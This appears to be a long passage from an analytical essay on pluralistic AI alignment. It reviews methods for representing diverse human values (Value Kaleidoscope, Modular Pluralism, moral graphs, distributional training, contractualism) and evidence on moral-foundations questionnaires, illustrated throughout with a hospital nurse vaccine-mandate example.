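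Varshney and colleagues conclude that developers should align systems for particular purposes and groups, and they distinguish three "scopes". Competence covers what the system must know, be able to do, or value. Transience is whether a requirement is permanent or applies only in a certain context. Audience ranges from one user to everyone. For example, a mental health system might emphasise individual therapy in the United States and family and social harmony in China. They hope that narrowing the scope far enough will remove most value conflicts before a system has to deal with them.

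That may work for choosing a counselling style, but it wouldn't help with the nurses, because a vaccination policy for one hospital already has a narrow scope and the nurses there could still be as divided as those in the 2021 survey. *Scopes of Alignment* is also a conceptual paper without experiments, and its counselling example contrasts two cultures without specifying who each sees as a victim.

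A system could apply the theory more directly by replacing a user's scores for care or purity with a record of the harms that the user perceives. For the question of whether a hospital should require its nurses to be vaccinated, the record might include these:

| Objection | Agent | Victim | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated nurses endanger patients | Nurse who refuses | Frail patient | Infection |
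| Dismissals leave wards short of staff | Hospital | Patients | Worse care |
| The vaccine isn't safe | Hospital | Nurse | Side effects |
| The injection is a sin | Hospital | Nurse's soul, or God | Defilement |
| My employer has no business forcing me | Hospital | Nurse | Loss of control over her body |

Unlike a list of the six foundations, this record includes the last objection and shows the manager which disagreements she could investigate. She can look up the rate of side effects and estimate how many nurses would resign, whereas a low score for loyalty gives her nothing to check.

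The two theories would also lead a system to respond differently to the nurse who thinks the injection is a sin. *Spanning our differences* explains disputes in medicine by how much weight people give each moral foundation. A system that followed it might tell the manager that this nurse cares more about purity than her colleagues do. One built on dyadic morality would ask the nurse what she thinks the injection would damage, and her answer would probably be more useful to the manager than a purity score. But the system could then treat her religious conviction as a false belief about risk that it ought to correct, which is the mistake psychologists' lists were supposed to prevent.

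The last row of the table is the hardest for the theory to explain. A nurse might agree that the vaccine is safe, and would happily have chosen it herself, but still object to her employer requiring it. Gray could say that losing control over her body is the damage. Haidt's group could reply that this stretches the meaning of "damage" in exactly the way they complained about, and that she objects to being dominated whether or not it damages her. The manager's safest course is to keep the nurse's own words beside whatever the system enters under "damage".

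A system that describes these harms may also change what people think of them. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of Womick's co-authors, says in a university article by Manne (2026) that messages highlighting a target's vulnerability "could meaningfully shift how people judge a given issue". In the experiment with the executive, a short writing exercise was enough to shift judgments. If the manager asks the system to draft a letter to her staff, the letter could win support for the mandate by describing a patient on a cancer ward, or opposition by describing a nurse who may lose her job, even if everything in it is true.

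## Values gathered from people instead of a fixed list

If it is safest for the manager to keep the nurse's own words, a designer might do without a list of categories. Every list so far leaves something out because of its author's theory, as Curry's leaves out purity. A designer who starts from what people say can include a consideration without first deciding whether it counts as a moral dimension. She can also record who raised it, which matters if only the nurses on one ward are worried about staffing.

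Researchers have tried several ways of doing this. In some of them, people play a smaller part than the idea suggests.

### Generating the considerations in a situation

*Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), by Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, uses 31,000 situations selected from 1.3 million that people had typed into the demo of Delphi, an earlier AI system for moral judgment. For each situation, GPT-4 listed values, rights and duties that might matter, and labelled whether each supports the act, opposes it or could do either. For example, honesty opposes lying to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being supports it. GPT-4 produced 218,000 entries, about seven per situation, including 12,800 different duties. That list is too long for anyone to read through, which is one reason to try compressing people's preferences into a few categories.

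The researchers then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on these entries. Given a new situation, it writes 100 candidate considerations, scores how relevant each one is, and discards the irrelevant and repetitive ones. To reach an overall judgment, it multiplies each consideration's relevance by how far it supports or opposes the act, and adds up the results. Users can give zero weight to considerations they reject. In a test on 200 situations, annotators preferred the largest version's lists to GPT-4's 58% of the time. They also tended to prefer longer lists, so length rather than quality may explain some of this preference.

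The main weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the values and people only checked them. In a sample of the data, all three annotators approved 91% of the entries, and annotators suggested a missing consideration just 0.35% of the time. That low rate is weak evidence of complete coverage, because it is much easier to approve a consideration on the screen than to notice one that isn't there. Kaleido's relevance scores also correlated at only about 0.3 with the share of people who thought a consideration was relevant. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have favoured the values of majority groups. They asked 613 people from varied backgrounds to judge some of the entries and found no significant differences between groups, but all of them lived in the United States. Other researchers started closer to what people say by drawing a taxonomy of 60 values from human rationales.

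### A main model that consults community models

Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, wanted to represent communities without retraining a large model. They took six copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and trained each on text from a different source: left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning writing, from either news or social media. When a user asks a question, each of these community models writes a comment. What the main model does next depends on the form of pluralism:

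- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all the comments in one response.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested outlook and bases its answer on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it works out how likely it would be to give each answer after reading each comment, then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

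They tested the method with six main models on four datasets. With ChatGPT as the main model, responses covered 50% more of the relevant values than the best alternative method did, but still only 29% of them. Adding community models for the cultures of different continents raised this to 38%. The list of relevant values came from *Value Kaleidoscope*, so the test measured how well responses matched the values GPT-4 had listed as relevant. On average, only about half of the community models' comments appeared in the main model's final response.

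The method also brought models' answers closer to survey answers from around the world, reducing the average distance by 15%. The reduction was 26% for the United States and 9% for Nigeria, probably because the community models had learned mostly from American sources. Adding a model trained on African cultural norms reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 7%. This is the best argument for the modular design, because a developer can add a missing community without starting again. Later papers, including *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), have used the method as a point of comparison.

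### Asking people which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman involved people much more directly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), they recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, for a process called moral graph elicitation:

1. A participant picks one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, and says what the chatbot should consider.
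2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about choices they have made and what they paid attention to when making them.
3. GPT-4 turns the answers into a "values card", which lists the things to pay attention to, and the participant can ask for changes.
4. GPT-4 merges cards that would direct someone's attention to the same things.
5. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether each person became wiser.
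6. If most of them say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second, for that type of situation.

One value counts as wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it clarifies what was important about the other value or balances it with something else. Arrows from values to wiser ones form a moral graph. PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for ranking web pages, then finds the top values, giving more weight to arrows from values that rank highly.

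The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89% of participants said the process represented them well, and 89% said their value had ended up in a fair place, even if others had voted that a different value was wiser. These results are encouraging for such divisive questions, but participants were judging the graph, and Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on it. GPT-4 wrote the stories, so a persuasive story could also have influenced the votes.

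A deeper problem is that this method also imposes a theory about what values are, because a card can describe what to pay attention to but can't be used to judge an act wrong. In one interview, a participant began by writing that abortion is murder and that the baby has a soul. GPT-4 asked about her life and her faith, then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage people to follow a false religion, and eventually accepted the card for fellow Christians only. The top value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises the user's own conscience. Her moral claim that abortion kills someone isn't on her card, although Klingefjord and colleagues think that interviews like this one get past ideology to what people care about.

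### A moral graph for the hospital

The hospital could use this method to ask its nurses what a system should consider when the manager asks about a vaccine mandate. A nurse might start by saying her employer has no business forcing her. If the interview then led her to describe an operation she once refused, her card might direct attention to whether people understand their options and can say no without punishment. Another nurse might start with "no jab, no job" and end with a card about patients who can't protect themselves.

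Suppose the nurses judge that protecting vulnerable patients is wiser than three narrower values: preventing outbreaks, avoiding infecting colleagues, and following infection rules. They judge a fifth value, protecting patients while leaving nurses a real choice, wiser still. Separately, they judge respect for each nurse's conscience wiser than two other narrow values. In a simple version of PageRank, each value starts with 1 point and receives 85% of the score of every value that points to it. The first column shows the scores when all of these values are kept separate, and the second shows the scores if GPT-4 merges the three narrow values about infection into one.

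| Value | Score | Score after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Protect vulnerable patients | 3.55 | 1.85 |
| Protect patients and leave nurses a real choice | 4.02 | 2.57 |
| Respect each nurse's conscience | 2.70 | 2.70 |

At first, the value that balances protection with choice ranks highest, although only one arrow points to it. If the hospital had counted arrows, protecting vulnerable patients would have ranked highest, by three arrows to one. PageRank gives a high rank to a value that improves on a popular one, as it is supposed to.

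After the merger, respect for conscience ranks first even though no nurse has changed her mind. So the hospital still faces the problem of how finely to divide a list, and now uses GPT-4 to determine whether two cards are the same. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of their participants felt that the merged card represented them well, but someone could be satisfied with a merged card without realising that it changed the ranking.

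A reliable graph would lead the system to look for ways of protecting patients that don't make a nurse choose between the injection and her job, but it wouldn't settle whether the manager should have a mandate. If there are no such ways, one side in the nurses' conflict has to lose. Klingefjord and colleagues say their process can't resolve such conflicts and suggest another method, such as voting.

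### Training a model on a population's answers

Distributional training needs survey questions and the share of people who gave each answer. For every question, the training algorithm calculates a loss,

−Σ P(answer) log Q(answer),

where P is the share of people who gave an answer and Q is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the two match. For the surveyed nurses, who split 59, 29 and 12, a perfect match gives a loss of 0.92. A model that gives the same three answers 69%, 30% and 1% of the time has a loss of 1.12, and the loss grows without limit as the probability of the third answer approaches zero. Total variation distance treated leaving out that answer as a small error, but this kind of training penalises it heavily.

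Nelson Jo tested the method in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, a 2026 workshop paper. He trained a small model, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, on most of 1,506 questions from Pew surveys of Americans. He measured the fit with a distance that accounts for how far apart the answers are, so confusing "top priority" with "should not be done" counts as a larger error than confusing it with "important". On questions left out of training, the average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Making the original model less confident in all its answers, without further training, reduced the distance only to 0.17.

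Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Training on nearly any topic improved the fit on the rest, and questions about COVID-19 were especially helpful for predicting trust in institutions. This suggests that a hospital could learn something about how its nurses would answer a new question from their answers to related ones, although Jo tested national opinion, not that of any profession.

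The training had side effects, however. The model trained on the Pew surveys became worse at multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Jo trained another copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess what 100 people said. That copy became better at general knowledge, but it left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. Jo can't fully explain the difference, and a larger model might respond differently. A developer would still need to check abilities that seem unrelated to the survey.

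Jo objects that *Modular Pluralism* assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Training a model on survey answers avoids this assumption, but the model then captures only how people answered, such as how many nurses said no, and not their reasons.

### What people could agree to

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) takes a contractualist approach. It proposes aligning AI with principles that people could agree to despite their different values, and that the system's makers could justify to everyone affected, rather than with the preferences people happen to have. If people haven't reached an agreement, the system could work out what they would agree to. The paper also points out that disagreement matters less when a system has little effect on others, because each person can then use it in their own way.

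*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) explains how a system could act on what people would agree to without holding a negotiation every time. It could follow an existing rule in ordinary situations, simulate a negotiation when the situation is unusual or the stakes are high, and sometimes ask the people themselves. In one formal version, the best agreement is the one with the highest Nash product, which the system calculates by multiplying together how much each party gains compared with having no agreement.

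Suppose that without an agreement each nurse decides for herself. The numbers in this table are again invented:

| Policy | Patients' gain | Objecting nurses' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require all nurses | 8 | −5 | No agreement |
| Require public-facing nurses only, with paid transfers | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Regular testing, better masks and extra sick pay | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The objecting nurses would reject the first policy because it leaves them worse off. The other two produce the same total gain, but the third has the higher product because it divides the gain more evenly. The 29% of nurses who oppose a mandate therefore have much more influence than they would in a vote.

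Their influence depends on what happens without an agreement. If the hospital would otherwise require vaccination for everyone, patients would lose 2 points under the second policy and 4 under the third, so they would reject both. Someone has to decide which starting point is fair before the system can calculate anything, and the nurses and the hospital disagree mostly about that.

Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent should open a colleague's protected file when it can't reach him. In the hard cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models prompted to follow rules often got these cases wrong, while models prompted to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computation. Letting the models choose between the two methods gave high accuracy with less computation. The researchers wrote the cases and used the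 contractualist solution as the correct answer, so the experiment shows that models can follow the method, not that its verdicts are right. A vaccine mandate is harder than their hard cases because at least one side may lose.

### Separating values from preferences

People's answers can be confused or express something other than their values. One nurse may refuse a vaccine after thinking about it for weeks, and another because her friends would mock her for getting it. A survey would record the same answer for both. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and leave out the reasons behind a choice. They also criticise instructions in ordinary language, such as a list of principles for a chatbot, because the text can include anything, even political slogans, and the model has to infer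 how the principles fit together.

"Full-Stack Alignment" recommends "thick models of value", which would record what people care about, why, and how their values are connected. It argues that institutions need these models as well as AI systems. A social media platform can reduce a user's wish for meaningful connection to "engagement", which its investors then reduce to revenue, so an AI system that perfectly served the platform would still fail the user. The paper's early examples include values cards and contractualist reasoning, but it acknowledges that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The people who developed the moral graph are also among the paper's main authors, so it shouldn't count as independent support for that method.

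Thick models are a reasonable answer to the problem of confused values, but someone has to decide which of a person's reasons reflect her values. Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without telling people what to say. But a system might classify the refusal of the nurse who worries about her friends as social pressure, while she considers it loyalty. Values cards help here because the nurse can read and correct her card, which she couldn't do with a label the system never showed her.

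### Who takes part, and how their views add up

Without a fixed list, the results depend heavily on who is asked. The 500 participants in the moral graph study were all Americans, and they chose from three questions written by the researchers. Defenders of these methods can reply that a bad sample is easier to fix than a bad theory. The hospital can interview night-shift nurses if it forgot them, and Feng and colleagues improved the results for African countries by adding one model. But people have to notice the omission first. A developer may also want to leave some groups out, and Feng and colleagues warn that someone could add a model trained on hateful material. Someone therefore still has to choose a list in advance, in this case a list of communities to include.

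Majorities can also override minorities. In a moral graph, an arrow needs the support of most of the people who vote on it. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that PageRank can still find expertise among a few participants. In their study, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among women who had considered having an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank results, while its position by direct votes fell slightly. This is a promising example, but only one, and most participants still had to recognise the value as wise. Contractualism protects a minority more reliably because anyone who would be worse off can refuse, but this also lets a small group block a policy that would save many patients.

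There is also a mathematical limit on combining people's views. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
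- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Klingefjord and colleagues hope to avoid this limit by collecting more than rankings. They cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that Arrow's result is a reason to use more information in collective decisions. Their graph records which situation a value applies to and how it improves on another, so it can sometimes remove a conflict that a vote would have to settle. They don't prove that this is enough. Their graph contained a small cycle, where the arrows led back to their starting point, and they ignored those arrows when they combined the results. The hospital's graph also failed a version of the third condition, because merging three other values changed the order of the top two.

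Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a system that only lists the nurses' considerations or reports how many nurses gave each answer, because neither task requires a group ranking. The manager who reads the list still has to choose a policy, and if she asks the nurses to rank the options, she will need a voting rule.

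## Whether surveys and ethnography find the same dimensions everywhere

If people's moral concerns came in the same few kinds everywhere, a designer could identify the kinds once and then measure only how much weight each group gives them. This would avoid the slow work of interviewing the nurses in every hospital. Psychologists have looked for such kinds using questionnaires, and anthropologists have used written descriptions of other societies.

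This hope combines the claims that moral dimensions are distinct and that they are universal. They are distinct if people's concern for one varies separately from their concern for the others, and universal if they occur in every society. Loyalty and respect for authority, for example, could be universal without being distinct, if both occurred in every society but people who cared more about one always cared more about the other.

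### How answers become factors

Suppose several hundred nurses rate how much they agree with four statements: that hospitals should relieve suffering, and that staff should show compassion, obey the rules and respect their seniors. The table shows invented correlations between their answers. A correlation is 1 if two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Relieve suffering | Show compassion | Obey the rules |
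|---|---|---|---|
| Show compassion | 0.64 | | |
| Obey the rules | 0.16 | 0.16 | |
| Respect seniors | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Factor analysis explains a pattern like this with factors, which are hidden variables that influence the answers. A statement's loading is its correlation with a factor. If one factor explained all the answers, the correlation between any two statements would be the product of their loadings. The correlation between obeying rules and respecting seniors would then be 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.64, or 0.04. It is actually 0.64, so one factor isn't enough.

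Two factors reproduce the table exactly if each statement has a loading of 0.8 on its own factor (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and the two factors correlate at 0.25 (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.16). The case for two factors weakens as the 0.16 correlations rise. At 0.64, the factors would correlate at 1, which makes them the same factor. At 0.70, the factors would have to correlate at 1.09, which is impossible. Such a result is often a sign that the researcher has assumed more factors than the data can support.

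Researchers can also compare their data with random answers, a method called parallel analysis. They calculate an eigenvalue for each component, which measures how much variation it accounts for, in multiples of the variation in a single question. The eigenvalues for the nurses' table are 1.96, 1.32, 0.36 and 0.36. Random answers would give values close to 1, so only the first two components account for more variation than chance would produce.

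The questions limit what any of these methods can find. If nobody had asked about rules and seniors, the second factor could not have appeared. If the researcher had added three rewordings of "obey the rules", those might have formed a factor of their own. A concern that every nurse holds equally strongly produces no factor, because there are no differences between nurses to correlate. Factor analysis shows how people differ, and these differences needn't match the parts of any one person's moral thinking.

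When researchers have a theory, they specify which questions belong to which factor and check how well this model reproduces the correlations in the data. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), which should ideally be above 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be below 0.06.

### Three, five or seven factors from one questionnaire

*Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has six scored questions for each of the original five foundations. In half the questions, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgments, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, and in the other half they rate their agreement with statements, such as one saying that all children need to learn respect for authority. A model with five factors fitted the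 answers better than models with one or two. But the respondents were self-selected visitors to a website that offered feedback on their morals, they all answered in English, and about 95% came from Western industrialised democracies.

Davies, Sibley and Liu (2014), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, tested the five factors against simpler models in a national sample of 3,994 New Zealanders, and later researchers count the result as support. Other validations also found that five factors fit the data better than fewer. But Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), report that the fit in these validations was still well below the usual thresholds.

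Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, looked for the questionnaire's factors without assuming there were five. They added nine questions about liberty and gave the questionnaire to 428 British voters. Parallel analysis indicated five factors, but one had only three questions and another had only two, both of which also loaded on another factor. Harper and Rhodes wanted a simple and coherent measure, so they kept the other three factors, which they called traditionalism, compassion and liberty.

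In a second sample of 322 people, they measured how the scores for the original foundations correlate:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.59 | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.18 | 0.05 | | |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.73 | |
| Purity | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The pattern resembles the invented table. Care and fairness go together, as do loyalty, authority and purity. Moral foundations researchers call the first group the individualising foundations and the second the binding foundations.

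The foundations within each group may be even more closely related than their raw correlations show, because imprecise scales lower correlations. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. Loyalty has a reliability of 0.74 and authority 0.79, so the correction raises their correlation from 0.73 to about 0.95. The corrected correlation between care and fairness is 0.93. In this sample, the questionnaire barely distinguished loyalty from authority, or care from fairness.

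The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker. In the second sample, the three-factor model initially had a CFI of only 0.77. Harper and Rhodes dropped the worst-fitting questions, which raised it to 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the original five factors and 0.66 for those five plus liberty. But the revised model covered only 18 questions, chosen partly by looking at the same data, while the rival models covered the full set. The liberty questions also had low internal consistency, with a reliability of 0.54. Still, a separate liberty factor appeared only because someone had added questions about it.

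Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, also found that none of the earlier models fitted adequately, but they concluded that those models had too few factors. Using five samples totalling 11,496 people, they kept care and fairness and divided the other three foundations into five: loyalty to clan, loyalty to country, hierarchy, purity and sanctity. Their model also needed broader individualising and binding factors, and a general factor that may partly reflect a tendency to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content.

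Some of the trouble comes from the questionnaire's use of two question formats. A person who rates one consideration as highly relevant may rate the others highly too, whatever they are about. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed five samples totalling 464,229 people and found that their model fit much better when it accounted for the format of each question. So some of the correlations that earlier researchers attributed to moral dimensions came from the question format.

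### Whether the questionnaire works the same way across countries

To compare countries, researchers need measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each group. They usually test for it in stages:

- **Configural invariance**: the same questions belong to the same factors in each group.
- **Metric invariance**: each question also has the same loading in each group.
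- **Scalar invariance**: people with the same underlying level of concern also give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to.

Comparing countries' average scores requires scalar invariance, which means that people who care equally about something give the same answers on average, whatever their country. Atari and colleagues mention the difficulty of translating for Iranians a question about whether some acts are wrong because they are "unnatural". If a translation sounds milder than the English, more people will agree with it, and people in that country will seem to care more about purity than they do.

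For the most demanding test, researchers gave a 20-question version of the questionnaire to students in 27 countries in 2012. They divided the countries into three sets of nine so they could revise the model on one set and try it on another. In every country in the first set, including the United States, the five-factor model produced at least one correlation above 1 between foundations, the impossible result described earlier.

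The researchers then pooled the answers from these nine countries and looked for a five-factor model that fit better. Only 10 of the 20 questions loaded most strongly on the foundation they were supposed to measure. The revised model ran properly in six of the next nine countries. Across those six, the comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.87 when the model required only that the countries share the same factors, and 0.62 when it also required scalar invariance. In the final set, the revised model ran in two of nine countries.

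The countries where it failed included England and the Philippines, so a hospital that employs nurses from both couldn't use this version to conclude that one group cares more about purity than the other.

Some of these problems may come from the method. The questionnaire had only four questions per foundation, and everyone answered them in the same order, which can inflate the correlations between neighbouring questions. The samples were also fairly small, at 139 to 411 students per country. But other questionnaires did better with the same students, including one that an international group of researchers had developed together from the start, so the choice of countries and students can't be the whole explanation.

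De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, found a similar problem with a Dutch translation. Answers to the short questionnaire from 1,496 students did not separate into five factors. A different scale based on the same foundations fitted well, although its five scores were highly correlated.

By contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* (Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz, 2019) reports data from 30 societies, collected with the short version of the questionnaire. The same five factors appeared in both WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD societies. The questions' loadings differed between the two groups, so the result supports a common set of factors more than it supports comparing scores. Atari and colleagues object to this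 two-way division. Grouping very different societies together can hide the differences between them, which may be why the five factors looked more stable here than they did country by country.

An earlier comparison by some of Atari's group suggests that the relationships between foundations also vary between countries. In the United States, care and fairness formed one cluster, and loyalty, authority and purity formed another, with no links between the two. In Iran, all five were much more closely connected. A system that treated these clusters as independent might represent Americans reasonably well but misrepresent Iranians.

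### The revised questionnaire

Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire to fix these problems. They decided in advance to measure six foundations, with equality and proportionality replacing fairness. They tested 116 questions on 3,360 people from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and gradually narrowed them to 50, from which they would choose the final 36. They dropped the questions about relevance. They then tested the new questionnaire on 3,902 people in 19 populations and reported good reliability and validity across cultures. In a further 1,410 people, it predicted other measures better than the original questionnaire did.

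This instrument was designed more carefully than the first, especially because the researchers drew on several countries while choosing the questions. It also supports treating equality and proportionality as separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale, since someone can want both less inequality and rewards that match effort.

But the way Atari and colleagues chose the questions limits what a good fit can show. They analysed the questions for each foundation separately and removed those that didn't belong with the rest. If the six sets then form six factors, people are answering each set consistently and distinguishing it from the others. That is evidence for the distinctions they tested, but it can't rule out a seventh factor. None of the sets was about liberty, so a liberty factor had little chance to appear. They also found that the relationships between the six foundations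 varied across populations, with different foundations most influential in different places.

Later tests are encouraging but few. The six factors fitted very well in a sample of 1,099 people in Türkiye chosen to resemble the national population. Data from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana tentatively supported the six foundations, but only weakly supported grouping them into individualising and binding. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) sets out a plan to test the factors and measurement invariance in about 1,200 people, but the results are not yet published.

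### Testing the seven kinds of cooperation

The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire asks about Curry's seven kinds of cooperation. *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict* (van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues, 2024) says that this questionnaire covers more of morality than the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and has better measurement properties. It cites earlier research, including the paper that introduced the questionnaire, as evidence that the seven kinds are distinct. Curry is a co-author of the 2024 paper, so this is not an independent assessment.

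They used it to test two disagreements between the theories. Moral foundations theory puts loyalty to family and loyalty to other groups under one foundation, and at the time of their research it also combined reciprocity with fairness. Curry separates both pairs. If he is right, each member of a pair might predict people's politics even after researchers control for the other. If family values and group loyalty were one concern, measuring group loyalty should not improve the prediction once researchers had measured family values precisely.

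Van Leeuwen and colleagues analysed existing surveys of 518 Americans, 552 Danes, 353 Dutch people and 1,337 Reddit users. They found some support for both distinctions, and conservatives consistently valued deference more. The data did not support most of their nine predictions, and they attribute this largely to poor model fit and imprecise measures of political views. Failed predictions would not refute Curry's list, because two concerns can be distinct even if they relate to politics in the same way. But the successes are also modest, and samples from three Western countries and Reddit can't show that seven separate concerns exist everywhere.

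Few researchers have compared the two theories' questionnaires directly, but participants in the Turkish sample completed both. The six foundations explained more of the variation in the researchers' other measures, which included moral behaviour with real money at stake. This favours the revised foundations for anyone who wants to predict what people will do. It doesn't establish that six is the right number, because a list can predict well because of one or two excellent scales, even if its other divisions are wrong.

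### Comparing acts instead of principles

All these questionnaires mostly ask people about their own principles. If moral judgments come from quick intuitions, as moral foundations theory holds, the answers may be a poor guide to how people judge.

In February 2022, researchers working with the polling company YouGov asked 1,598 British and 2,375 American respondents to judge specific acts. Each respondent saw six pairs of violations and chose which was more wrong, or said they were about the same. One pair contrasted a man lying about how many days he had taken off work, a fairness violation, with a man leaving his dog out in the rain as punishment, a care violation. The survey used 74 violations, including at least nine for each of the original five foundations.

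To analyse the choices, the researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each act a severity score. Leaving ties aside, if two acts have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that someone calls the first one worse is

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Respondents choose each of two equally severe acts half the time, and they choose an act whose score is one point higher about 73% of the time. The researchers treated each score as an average for the foundation plus an amount specific to the act, and let the foundations' averages vary with the respondent's political views. If conservatives and liberals have different moral intuitions, this interaction between ideology and foundation should explain a lot.

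Political orientation explained very little of the variation in how severely people judged the acts. More extreme liberals and conservatives differed over care, authority and loyalty in the direction that moral foundations theory predicts, but these differences were small compared with the differences between acts. They did not differ systematically over purity, supposedly one of the main things that divides the two sides. Severity scores from people on the left and right correlated at 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. Even between strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States, the scores correlated at 0.82.

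In April 2023, the researchers asked 2,321 other Americans to compare items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in the same way. The correlation between left and right was only 0.37. Between strong liberals and strong conservatives it was 0.05, although that estimate is very uncertain. Because both experiments used paired comparisons, the difference must come mostly from what people were comparing. Liberals and conservatives describe their principles differently but tend to agree about which everyday acts are worse.

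Two features of the study limit what this agreement shows. First, the violations varied widely in severity, and people of any political outlook can agree that a cruel act is worse than a rude one. This raises the correlation even if they disagree about acts closer in severity. Second, the researchers chose violations without overt political content, so people who agree about the dog in the rain may still disagree about a vaccine mandate.

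The foundations explained only 38% of the variation in severity in Britain and 31% in the United States. Most of the variation was between acts that violated the same foundation, so knowing what a person did predicts how bad people will think it is better than knowing that the act was disloyal. A steerable system that represents a conservative nurse by giving extra weight to authority and purity in every case may therefore reproduce how she describes her values but exaggerate how much her judgment of a colleague who lies or neglects a patient differs from other people's.

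### What the ethnographic records can show

Surveys mostly reach people who can answer a questionnaire online. For their 2019 paper on the seven kinds of cooperation, Curry and his colleagues instead used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies around the world. They took passages about ethics from 60 societies and recorded whether people there considered each cooperative behaviour good or bad.

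Of 962 such judgments, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others. Curry's theory can explain this as a conflict between respect for property and bravery. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies and were about equally common in every region.

In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the test to 256 societies. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven values and used a computer to count how often the words occurred in accounts of another 196 societies. They again found most of the values in most societies, with minor variations by region and by how people obtained their food. They considered the method valid because its results agreed well enough with the earlier hand coding.

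These results, 961 positive judgments out of 962, are strong evidence that people in very different societies approve of helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. They would be hard to explain if moral approval of cooperation were peculiar to Western culture.

However, the researchers counted only the values on Curry's list, so the count can't decide between that list and one that includes purity. A rule about pure and impure food could have appeared in all 60 societies without changing the result. An anthropologist may also not have written about property even if people cared about it. And when an anthropologist reported that a society values deference, the report may reflect what its elders said rather than what younger people thought.

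Word counts by themselves also don't show whether a word such as "brother" refers to a relative or a fellow member of a group, or whether a passage describes a duty or reports that people ignore it. The larger number of societies makes the finding less dependent on the original sample, but both tests use the same archive and theory and have one researcher in common.

### Distinctness and universality

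The ethnographic tests don't measure how individuals within a society differ, so they can't show that the seven values are distinct. In the nurses' table, the evidence for two factors came from people who scored high on one pair of statements and low on the other. A passage recording praise for both loyalty and deference doesn't show whether some people value one highly and not the other. Every society could approve of all seven values even if, in some societies, the people who care most about one nearly always care most about the others.

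A failed test of measurement invariance can show that a questionnaire doesn't separate five concerns in the same way in Peru and Japan, but it can't show that people in either country lack one of them. Purity, for example, could matter in both places but take forms that the same four questions don't capture.

The surveys best support a broad distinction between concern for individuals and concern for the group and its order, though even this is clearer in Britain and the United States than in Iran. There is also reasonable evidence for separating equality from proportionality, and some for separating family values from group loyalty. The evidence for any exact number of dimensions is much weaker, since researchers have found both three and seven factors using largely the same questions.

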